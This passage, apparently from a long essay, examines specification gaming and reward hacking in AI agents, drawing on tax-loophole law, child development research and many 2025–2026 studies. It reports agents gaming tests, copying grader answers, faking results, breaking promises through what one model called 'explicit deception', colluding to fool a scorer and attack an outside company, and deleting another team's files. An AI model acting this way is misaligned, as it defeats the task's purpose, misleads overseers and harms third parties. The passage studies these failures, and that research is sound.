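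Congress could instead have added a sentence requiring a new company to exist for at least a year, but taxpayers could then have waited a year and a day. The Court changed how the law applied without changing its words, by asking what the exception was for. In 2010, Congress wrote a related doctrine, called "economic substance", into the tax code. It requires a transaction to meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from its effect on taxes, and to have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Canada and many other countries have general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authorities deny a tax benefit when an arrangement follows the wording of the law but defeats its purpose.

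The legal scholar David Weisbach explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why tax law needs standards of this kind. When a rule gives the wrong answer for a rare transaction, taxpayers seek that transaction out, so it stops being rare. The mistake would do little harm if people made the transaction only by accident. Suppose people make a million transactions a year, and a rule wrongly saves them $10,000 on one in a thousand. The loss is $10 million. If advisers then restructure 5% of all transactions to fit the mistake, the loss becomes $500 million. Lawmakers who rely on wording alone therefore have to write detailed rules for situations that hardly anyone would otherwise be in. A general standard against abuse lets them keep the rules simpler.

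Like the advisers, an agent that optimizes for the text of its instruction makes the author's rarest oversight the most likely outcome. But tax law also shows the drawbacks of a general standard. In *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, Nielsen (2021) describes how judges who give priority to a statute's text have increasingly rejected or limited anti-abuse doctrines because they worry that these doctrines make it harder for taxpayers to rely on the law. Critics answer that such judges legitimize abusive tax shelters. In *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law*, Choi (2019) writes that the doctrines traditionally weigh the facts of a taxpayer's case and ignore the statute, but that some judges consider the statute anyway, which leads to inconsistency and confusion.

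Adding "and don't use any tricks" to a prompt involves a similar tradeoff. The phrase covers shortcuts that the prompt's writer never thought of, but nobody can tell from the words alone what counts as a trick. In tax law, a court decides this afterwards, and the taxpayer pays if the court disagrees. An AI agent has to decide for itself while it works, so it has to go beyond the literal text.

The comparison with taxpayers is limited because taxpayers understand what the legislature wants and prefer to keep their money. Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues, in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, define exploiting a loophole as understanding the intended meaning but choosing a different one that the words also allow. They warn that it is anthropomorphic to assume AI systems do the same. For example, the program that made a broken sorting routine return an empty list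 did not represent what its designers meant.

Research on children suggests why people use loopholes. *Learning Loopholes* reports four studies with 733 participants. Children began to use loopholes at around five or six. They thought a loophole would get them into less trouble than refusing, and expected other children to use one more often when child and adult wanted different things. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* surveyed 260 parents about 425 children and found that the behaviour began at the same age and tapered off from around nine or ten. It attributes the behaviour to children having goals that conflict with an adult's while under pressure to cooperate.

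Adults don't always accept literal compliance as an excuse. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people can hold someone culpable for violating the spirit of a law even if they kept to its letter. According to *Skirting the Sacred*, people judge using a loophole less harshly than open refusal in neutral situations, but in an experiment with 360 participants they judged the two equally bad when the matter was moral.

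Instructions between people can stay short partly because people expect to be blamed for bad results. An employee who closed every ticket unanswered would probably be fired, even if they had followed the manager's sentence exactly. Because an employee expects this, the manager needs the four extra sentences only for an agent that gives blame no weight.

Language models can behave much like the children when a prompt gives them a goal that conflicts with the user's request. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many of some object, such as gold rings, as they could, but also to comply with the user, who then asked for "some". In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one, and having 10,000 to give made no difference. When asked separately, it always answered correctly that the user wanted more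 than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave away one, but models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's answers tended to give more. The experimenters supplied the conflicting goal, so the results don't measure how often a model would have one of its own.

### When the edits run out

Rewording an instruction after each failure can eventually produce a sound instruction, or it can go on indefinitely. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested this with 72 simulated systems of rules covering areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, they took real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed, and removed the corrections. They then trained a language model to propose plans that scored well under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found one, they added a rule against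 it, and any later plan that broke that rule scored zero.

The model kept finding loopholes as rules were added. New rules often closed the obvious version of a loophole but left the mechanism behind it intact, so the model moved on to subtler versions. In the 32 historical cases, it rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that real authorities had closed. It found only 43% when it saw the growing list of rules but was not trained on the scores, so its success depended partly on optimization pressure. Training also encouraged the model to keep looking by giving extra reward to plans that beat the best score so far. An agent that stopped at an adequate plan would probably have tested the rules less thoroughly.

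Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, had more success with automatic tests of computer work. One task they examined asks an agent to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions. Agents passed the test without setting up the screen by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process with the right name, or replacing the program that lists resolutions with a script that printed the expected answer. A test that checks for only one of these tricks still allows the other two.

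The researchers therefore repaired the test in a loop. One language model tries to cheat the test, a second changes the test to block the trick, and a third attempts the task honestly to confirm that a proper solution still passes. On KernelBench, a collection of programming tasks, the loop stopped every known trick they tried, and the repairs also held against models much stronger than the ones that made them. All the KernelBench tasks they used share the same checking program, so a repair made for one task protects the others. On Terminal Bench, a more varied collection, many of the known tricks still worked.

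The loop includes an honest attempt because edits can block legitimate work as well as the shortcut. On KernelBench, where a single reference solution replaced the third model, the repairs also blocked a legitimate programming tool, and the check missed this because the reference solution didn't use that tool. Written instructions can fail in the same way. If a manager responds to a bad week with "never close a ticket", the rule prevents the shortcut but also prevents tickets from being closed when the work is done.

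Some edits can remove many more shortcuts than others. If an agent has 1,000 shortcuts, removing them one at a time takes 1,000 edits, but ten edits that each remove half of the remaining shortcuts leave about one. Broad edits usually change what counts as success or remove something that many shortcuts need. Hoang's definition changed what counted as success by telling Astra what the test was supposed to measure. A narrower edit, such as a ban on Stockfish, would have left every other chess engine available.

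*Maco-RL* (2026) describes a fix that left the instructions unchanged. During early training and testing on programming tasks, models found the answers in the project's saved history, in a build folder or in a parallel copy of the source code. The developers deleted those copies, along with any installed versions of the project. A model can't copy a deleted solution, however its task is worded. But the developers learned which copies to delete by watching models use them.

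This way of learning works when someone notices each failure and can undo it. The help-desk manager could replace the four sentences with one: "A ticket is closed when the customer confirms that the problem is gone." This rule excludes all four shortcuts, since none of them produces a confirmation. It may still allow others, such as pestering customers until they agree, and the manager could correct that the following week. But if the agent had deleted the ticket database and nobody had kept a backup, rewording the instruction would not restore it.

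## Whether understanding the intention prevents gaming

The main objection to the whole argument is that an agent clever enough to find loopholes nobody considered should also be clever enough to see that nobody wants them exploited. For example, an agent that can get into a company's ticket database and delete it ought to know that the company wants to keep it. The objection has grown stronger with language models, because they usually understand requests well, including what people leave unsaid.

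### The nanny and the dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, made the objection before such models existed. He criticized, among other things, a scenario from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in which a superintelligence with the goal of maximizing human happiness rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars, because that is easier than building a world they would enjoy. Loosemore writes that if a person proposed this, most of us would question that person's sanity. He also cites Hibbard's answer to the story of the microscopic smiley faces, which is that the AI in the story is supposedly intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

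Designers could add code that checks each plan with the programmers. Yudkowsky had considered this and warned that an AI told to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they approved. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to consult people before acting would operate on them without asking. His objection is strong if the code requires the AI to ask first, since that rule forbids the surgery, but weaker if the code only scores the AI on approval, since the surgery would raise its score.

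Loosemore argues that these scenarios depend on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine never reconsiders its conclusions. But an intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it had to cut some of its searches short, so it should suspect its own reasoning when the programmers call the plan a mistake. A machine that knew it was fallible but acted as if it weren't would contradict itself, and Loosemore expects that it would redesign itself to take more account of context.

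Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2013 by describing a genie that knows what the wisher means but doesn't care. A superintelligence might understand the wish "I wish for my values to be fulfilled" better than the person who made it, but that understanding would be part of its model of the world, which is separate from its goal. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum reply to Loosemore, applies the same distinction to the programmers' protests. The AI correctly concludes that the programmers now regard its goal as a mistake, but it carries on because nobody gave it the goal of doing what they want.

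Suppose the help-desk agent's only goal is a count of zero. It can doubt whether the count is really zero, perhaps because the report updates slowly, and check again. If the manager protests, "That isn't what I meant," the agent learns about the manager's intention but gains no reason to doubt the count. It can therefore admit to every weakness on Loosemore's list and still delete the database. The protest is evidence of a mistake only if the agent's goal is to do what the manager meant, and in that case a single protest should stop it.

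Loosemore and Bensinger disagree about what a goal contains. Loosemore treats "make people happy" as a rough pointer, whose details the machine should keep working out with people's help. Bensinger treats it as a finished criterion, so any duty to keep working out the details has to be part of the criterion too. He thinks telling the machine to do things "in the way that I mean" would help little, because programmers would have to build that instruction into an early version, before it was clever enough to understand the phrase, and they can't ask the later superintelligence how to do it.

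Bensinger is right that an agent can understand what someone wants and pursue something else, as con artists do. But this shows only that such a machine is possible. His point about timing assumes that programmers write the goal by hand before the machine can understand what they want, whereas developers of language models have built the understanding first and set the goal afterward.

### What language models changed

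These developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, from which it learns what people usually mean. When they then train it to follow instructions, they can train it to use that understanding.

Readers of Yudkowsky's story about the burning building have argued over whether this refutes him. One wrote that instruction-following models were already fairly safe genies whose only power was to write text. A user who tells such a model what they want will generally get it.

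In reply, Yudkowsky distinguished what a system believes from what it steers towards. If a model correctly answers questions about the woman in the building, its beliefs include the information that specifies what people want. Getting that information into its preferences is a separate task, and he took no position in his essay on how difficult that would be.

Matthew Barnett objected that this missed the point. He argued that language models don't just know what a request means but also carry it out as the user meant it, which is evidence about how they act. If the trouble starts only at a higher level of capability, he wanted Yudkowsky to say which level. He described a possible future model that matched a 99th-percentile person at long computer-based tasks, generally did what people intended and let them shut it down, and he asked whether it would count against the theory.

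The demand is fair, because nobody can test a theory that always predicts trouble only from models slightly more capable than the latest one. Barnett is also right that everyday obedience is evidence about how a model behaves. But most everyday requests give a model no reason to depart from the user's intention, so they reveal little about what it will do when its training has given it such a reason.

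Another participant in the discussion gave a small example of such a case. Every week for about a year, they asked ChatGPT for a poem that didn't rhyme, and nearly always received one that did. When questioned, ChatGPT could identify the rhyming words. A much weaker model from the same company, which had not gone through the same training on human ratings, wrote unrhymed verse easily. The participant suspected that the ratings had taught ChatGPT to treat rhyme as the safe choice. A later version sometimes got the poem right. Still, the request was clear, and ChatGPT seems to have had the knowledge it needed to comply.

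### What a literal agent may do with its understanding

Defenders of strictly literal agents can't answer the argument by pointing to a model's good understanding, because their policy requires the agent to ignore much of that understanding. A help-desk agent may know that the manager wants customers to get answers. It can use this knowledge to work out what "open ticket" means, since it has to interpret the words somehow. But if it rejects an action that satisfies the instruction because the manager would hate the result, it has added a condition to the instruction and is no longer strictly literal.

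Workers in a labour dispute sometimes "work to rule", following every regulation to the letter to slow the service down. Their managers can't end the protest by explaining what the regulations are for, because the workers already know. A literal agent that understands people may even have more ways to game its instructions, such as talking customers into withdrawing their support tickets.

So if agents reliably know which actions their authors would reject, that is a reason to replace strict literal compliance with a policy of avoiding those actions. It is a separate question whether an agent that follows inferred intentions is easier to predict.

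A defender of literal compliance could have the agent act only on the text but warn the author about surprises. Before deleting the database, it would tell the manager that this satisfies the instruction but is probably unwelcome. The manager keeps control, and nobody has to trust the agent's guess about what to do instead. But this is a mild, probably useful departure from literal compliance, because the agent delays an action the text allows based on what the manager intended. It also needs to understand that intention well to decide which of its hundreds of actions deserve a warning.

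### Text, intention and score

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores from a grader, which is often a program. The model may come to pursue a high score for its own sake, and the behavior that earns one can differ from both the text of an instruction and the intention behind it.

Suppose a programmer tells an agent, "Make the shipping test pass without editing the test file." The test expects a certain parcel to cost €14 to send, but the program correctly charges €16. The programmer has overlooked a change in the price list. Of the 20 tests in the file, this one and four unrelated ones fail. The grader counts the passing tests.

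| What the agent does | Satisfies the text? | Satisfies the intention? | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the program charge €14 for that parcel | Yes | No | 16 of 20 |
| Keeps the charge at €16 and reports that the test is out of date | No | Yes | 15 of 20 |
| Rewrites the test file so that everything passes | No | No | 20 of 20 |

A literal agent would undercharge for the parcel, and an agent that followed the intention would report the outdated test. An agent that pursued the score would rewrite the file, even though the programmer had explicitly forbidden it. Under the original argument, the author could at least be confident that a capable agent would satisfy the text. With a score-seeking agent, the author can't be confident of even that, and must know what the agent expects a grader to reward in order to predict what it will do.

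*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case. A user asked for an odd number, but the model could also see a block of data describing a grader that rewarded even ones. The model explicitly disregarded the request to satisfy the grader. It was a copy of OpenAI's o3 saved near the end of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers picked the example by hand, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

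Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They distinguish it from reward hacking, which is a particular way of getting a high score. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests is hacking its reward, but it may have no general tendency to consider what graders reward.

### Questioning o3

The agent that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners had no concept of a race, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, describes o3 doing similar things with a far better understanding of its task. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scoring system compared the program's output with a correct answer. The program o3 wrote searched the computer's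 memory for the answer the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the step that let the system time it properly, so it appeared to finish almost instantly.

After o3 produced this plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks where it had exploited the scoring, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted, so o3 was not always aware that its exploits were unwelcome.

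o3 gave those answers after making its plan, and being asked may have made it notice a problem it hadn't considered while working, as can happen with people. METR partly addressed this in another task by adding instructions beforehand, telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. It ran each version 20 times. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned an exploit in most of the runs. When o3 had been told not to cheat, planning to cheat violated the literal instructions as well as the intention.

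In Hoang's chess test, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra stopped using the engine after a change of a few words. The two results don't conflict, because the models and tasks were different. They show that rewording can fix a failure when the model is trying to follow the words but has read them differently from their author, and that it can do much less when the model is pursuing something else.

When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the model could probably recognize the scenario as contrived, and that models may treat some tests as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome. The test also used tasks on which o3 was especially prone to such behaviour. Across a larger and more varied set of tasks, METR detected it in only 0.7% of runs.

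Human programmers who attempted METR's tasks could also have cheated, and they earned more money for better scores. METR knows of only one who exploited a task as the models did, though people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. The models received no reward for their scores on these tests. According to METR, they had learned to exploit scoring systems during training and did it again in a setting that resembled training.

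### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Asking a model what it aims to do is informative only if it answers accurately, and observing its behaviour often doesn't reveal its aim. A model that aims to satisfy its grader and one that aims to do what people intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

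They began with matters of style, such as whether a program puts text in single or double quotation marks, which makes no difference to how a Python program runs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos, according to which the grader preferred single quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use single quotation marks, the effect of the grader is

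gap = R(grader prefers single, leadership double) − R(grader prefers double, leadership single).

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 1, one that always follows the leadership has a gap of −1, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0.

Each copy needed two opposing beliefs because a single one gave misleading results. In an early trial, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it only that European law favored a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and adopted the style. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a model might not believe such odd claims in a prompt, or might realize it was being tested.

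The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it mostly worked, but a model trained to please users appeared to slightly favor the grader.

The researchers then used the method to study honesty in a test where the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gets a programming task it can complete only by breaking that promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

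| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and that it should therefore make the promise and break it. In its reasoning, it called this "explicit deception". It understood and had considered what its developers wanted, but did something else because it expected a better score.

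The late checkpoint was also the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Someone who saw only those runs would have concluded that training had improved it. Anyone who knew what it believed about its grader could have predicted its behaviour fairly well, but a supervisor who knew only the promise could not have told which model they were dealing with.

The gaps that involved the grader grew over training. The growth was clear on some sets of programming tasks, and smaller and less certain on others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership, the gaps changed comparatively little. Better recall of the documents in later checkpoints would have widened every gap, so it does not seem to explain this difference.

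The documents also seem to have done more than change beliefs about the grader. Both versions made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because so much text about honesty primed it to be honest. The difference between the versions is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks where cheating was rewarded. Both had learned to alter the tests that checked their work. The average gap in favour of the grader on a question of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so these models had apparently learned something more general than how to alter them.

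The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Safety training might have reduced the reward-seeking, but it might also have taught the model that graders reward looking honest. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always make a model more inclined to follow its grader, and nobody yet knows how typical o3 is.

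### Why training might favour the score

A habit can spread through training even if the grader never rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy simulation in which some actions had an extra trait, but the reward depended only on each action's quality. Training made the trait more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones.

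The study tracks such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it is

change in the trait's share = Cov(w, z) / average w,

where z is 1 for attempts that show the trait and 0 for the rest, and w is how strongly training reinforces each attempt. Suppose half of a model's attempts include some thought about the grader, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 50% of the others. If training reinforces only successes, the covariance is 0.025 and the average of w is 0.55, so the share of attempts that include such thoughts rises by about 4.5 points, to 54.5%. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches 86% after ten rounds. The thoughts don't need to have caused the successes, as long as they keep occurring together.

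Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts. A trick that works for only one kind of task gets about 1,000 chances to be useful if the attempts cover 10 kinds, but about 10 chances if they cover 1,000. Working out what the grader checks could help in all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

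*Physics of RL* studied the same question in a toy model and found that enough variety can make reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes is almost a straight line on a log-log graph, so each time the starting frequency drops tenfold, the variety must be multiplied by roughly the same factor for reward-seeking to win.

Reward-seeking works in almost every environment, but arithmetic and working out what the user wants are also useful in many of them. Varied training should strengthen these skills too, which may partly explain why language models follow ordinary requests so well. Whether a model follows the intention or the grader depends partly on the tasks where the two conflict. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that when breaking safety rules yields more reward even after penalties,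 training can favour treating the rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what the people who wrote them want.

Suppose the grader rewards the intended behaviour in 98 out of 100 tasks and an unwanted shortcut in the other two. On the 98 tasks, a skilled reward-seeker does as well as an agent that follows the intention, and it does better on the other two, so training favours it. If the developers find and correct the two faulty tasks, the reward-seeker loses that advantage. But it now earns full marks on all 100 tasks by doing what the developers intended, so further training on them does not penalise its reward-seeking.

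## What tests show as language models become more capable

Most tests of gaming in language models count two kinds of failure together. An agent may satisfy its instruction by means nobody wanted, as the original argument predicts. It may also get a good score by breaking its instruction, like the agent in the shipping example that rewrites a test file the programmer told it to leave alone. A rise in unwanted literal successes as models improve would support the argument directly. A rise in broken instructions would be worrying too, but a defender of literal agents could fairly reply that an agent that ignores its instruction isn't literal. A cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the instruction was.

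### Shortcuts that obey the text and shortcuts that break it

In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety results. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent from the tracker that was told to free up space in a shared build cache, which stores files so that programmers don't have to rebuild the same software. The agent met the literal request by deleting a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

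The deletion freed up space, so the agent satisfied the request. Whoever wrote the request could have been nearly certain that it would. To foresee the side effect, though, the writer would have needed to know which file the agent would choose and who was using it. An agent whose account could delete only its own team's files could not have done this harm, just as the weak help-desk agent can't delete the ticket database. The agent's failure to report violated the instructions only if they called for a report.

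The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, counts broken rules instead. Its July 2026 paper, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or forbidden by the rules. In AISI's cyber tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. It may attack only the target. Models cheated by searching the internet for solutions, attacking other systems (including the one they were running on) and probing the test software to see if it would leak the answer. A model that does any of this may find the right flag, but it has broken the written rules of its task.

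Some benchmarks contain both kinds of shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to search a large service log for entries that met certain conditions and write their identifiers to a file. The honest method takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 looked through the task folder, found the grader's list of answers and copied it in two steps. The identifiers were correct, so o3 satisfied the instruction on a strict reading. A user who only needed the list would have had little to complain about, but the result would not have shown a tester whether o3 could search a log.

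Another task set out five steps for preparing data, then training and evaluating a predictive model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and noticed that the program never opened the trained model. The agent then submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures, and the submission passed the automatic check. Thaman recorded both this run and o3's as exploits, but only o3's could be literal compliance, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero had not carried out the steps in its instruction.

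### Before and after reasoning training

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four models with earlier versions of themselves, which removes many of the differences between companies' products. In three of the pairs, developers made the later model by training the earlier one to reason, using reinforcement learning on material that included mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. The fourth pair, from the OLMo family, differs slightly because the earlier model had already learned from other models' written reasoning.

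The tests covered eight settings, including an easy and a hard version of the same programming task. The last column of this table gives a strict reading of each prompt.

| Setting | The model's task | What counted as gaming | Does it satisfy the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Give each customer a link for rating the model | Leaving out the link more often for angry customers | No |
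| Data entry | Complete every task in a folder, though one task file is empty | Inventing an answer for the empty file | Unclear |
| Email assistant | Mark each email "read" or "ignore" for the user | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant | Unclear |
| Sales | Record confirmed sales, with a quota to reach | Reaching the quota with an invalid sale | No |
| Programming (easy and hard) | Solve a problem and pass its tests, one of which is wrong | Passing every test | Partly |
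| Multiple choice, scoring hint | Answer a question after learning that the grader favours a wrong answer | Giving that wrong answer | Unclear |
| Multiple choice, reward | Choose between a good action and a bad one that earns more | Choosing the bad action | Yes |

The programming settings come closest to the original argument. Suppose a problem asks for a program that adds two numbers, and one of its tests expects 2 + 2 to give 5. To pass every test as requested, the program must treat that case specially, which contradicts the problem's description.

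In all four pairs, the model with more reasoning training gamed more often. The relative increase was 32% in the OLMo pair and between 56% and 170% in the other three. An increase of 170% would turn a rate of 10% into 27%. The rate roughly quadrupled on average in data entry and the two programming settings, and rose by 43% in the other settings. The models may have learned shortcuts from the programming problems in their training, or a style of reasoning that leads to shortcuts, but the researchers could not tell which.

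Some of the increase came from greater ability. Before the extra training, models struggled to make any progress on the data-entry task, so they could not game it. This fits the claim that a stronger agent can reach more of the actions that satisfy an instruction. But the researchers deliberately chose shortcuts that even a weak model can take, such as leaving out a link, so a higher rate in such settings probably reflects a change in the model's inclinations more than in its abilities.

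Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training focused on imitating examples, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%, the highest rate of the 13 models tested. The shared initial training can't explain this gap, but reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, because the models' later training was entirely different.

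Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the low end of Thaman's results and exploited shortcuts in 0% of runs. The samples were small, with 40 single tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks for each model. A model that exploited shortcuts 4% of the time would have about a 5% chance of showing no exploits in 75 runs.

Letting a model reason for longer can increase its search without retraining it. In the study of the eight settings, all six models tested this way gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also gamed less with more effort in at least one setting. In the sales task, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales when they reasoned for longer, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as they did at high effort. Extra reasoning seems able to help a model find a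 shortcut or to give it time to reject one.

### When the honest route is hard or closed

ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini released in 2025, uses programming tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. As Thaman explains, any solution that passes must exploit the tests, so nobody needs to judge whether a pass was legitimate. If the instruction is "pass the tests", every exploit that doesn't modify the tests also satisfies it literally. The benchmark shows how a model behaves when it cannot succeed honestly, which may differ from how it behaves on ordinary work.

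Thaman's own tasks could always be solved honestly, but models still exploited shortcuts more often when the tasks were harder. They did so 2.3% of the time on average in chains of five small, simple tasks, compared with 8.1% in chains of five realistic ones. Models that almost never exploited shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Thaman suggests that commercial models' training suppresses gaming only while the models can still reach an honest solution.

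If so, greater capability affects the rate in opposite directions. Let h be the share of tasks that a model can't do honestly, f the chance that it finds a shortcut in such a task, and t the chance that it takes a shortcut it has found. The rate of gaming is then

rate = h × f × t.

Suppose a weak model can't do 40% of its tasks, finds a shortcut in a quarter of those, and takes half of the shortcuts it finds. It then games 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5% of all its tasks. A stronger model fails at only 10% of the tasks but finds a shortcut in 80% of the ones it fails. If it also takes half of the shortcuts it finds, it games 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4% of all tasks. The stronger model's overall rate is slightly lower, but on tasks that neither model can do honestly, it would game 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the weak model.

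The formula leaves out shortcuts that a model takes to save effort, as o3 may have done with the service log. But it does show why a benchmark of easy tasks and a benchmark of impossible ones could rank the same two models in opposite orders.

AISI accidentally misconfigured one of its cyber tests, making it impossible to solve, but the model being tested kept trying. It wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

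A much larger incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and capture a flag. According to Redwood Research, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

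The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check whether they had captured the flag in the intended way, so they evidently had some idea what that way was. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group, which doesn't fit the simple picture of an agent choosing whatever scores best on its own task. These agents were a small minority of those that OpenAI ran, but nobody could have predicted from a capture-the-flag task that they would attack another company.

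Communication between agents can make cheating more common. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents learned at the start that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, so an agent that cheated to pass them met the stated condition. In the first round, before the team's shared record contained any work, 33% of agents cheated. Cheating rose to 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

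Cheating still spread after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, with 34% of agents cheating in that case. Agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no such cheat). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The cheating rate of agents working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agents will behave in a team.

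### Adding a way out or a ban

Some gaming on impossible tasks may occur because the instructions demand an answer to every question and provide no way to report a problem, so a made-up answer may be the only way to comply. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* tested this by adding a sentence that allowed models to skip an unsolvable task or give up.

In data entry, adding one sentence brought gaming below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. A defender of literal agents can count this as a success, since such a small change fixed most of the problem. The added sentence worked less well in the programming settings. Across all three settings where the researchers tried it, rates fell sharply for models from OpenAI and xAI but stayed level or rose slightly for the others.

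The researchers also tried forbidding the exact shortcut in each of the eight settings, for example by telling the model not to write special code for individual tests. The ban reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated invalid sales but made much less difference in programming. A model that still writes special code for a test after such a ban is disobeying the literal instruction, so literal compliance can't explain the gaming that remains. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that agents sometimes disregard such instructions even while mentioning them in their written reasoning.

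These bans probably worked better than an ordinary user's would, because the researchers already knew which shortcut to forbid. Efroni (2026) studied that difference in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by planting detectable shortcuts in computer tasks and varying how much the prompt revealed about them. Shortcuts are hardest to prevent when the prompt writer has not anticipated them, as with the shared file in the build cache.

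Changing the environment helped more than most of the prompts did. Simple protections cut exploits in Thaman's benchmark from about 6.5% of runs to about 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. When Thaman removed the folder containing the grader's answers, o3 searched the service log honestly.

### The most capable models are often among the most honest

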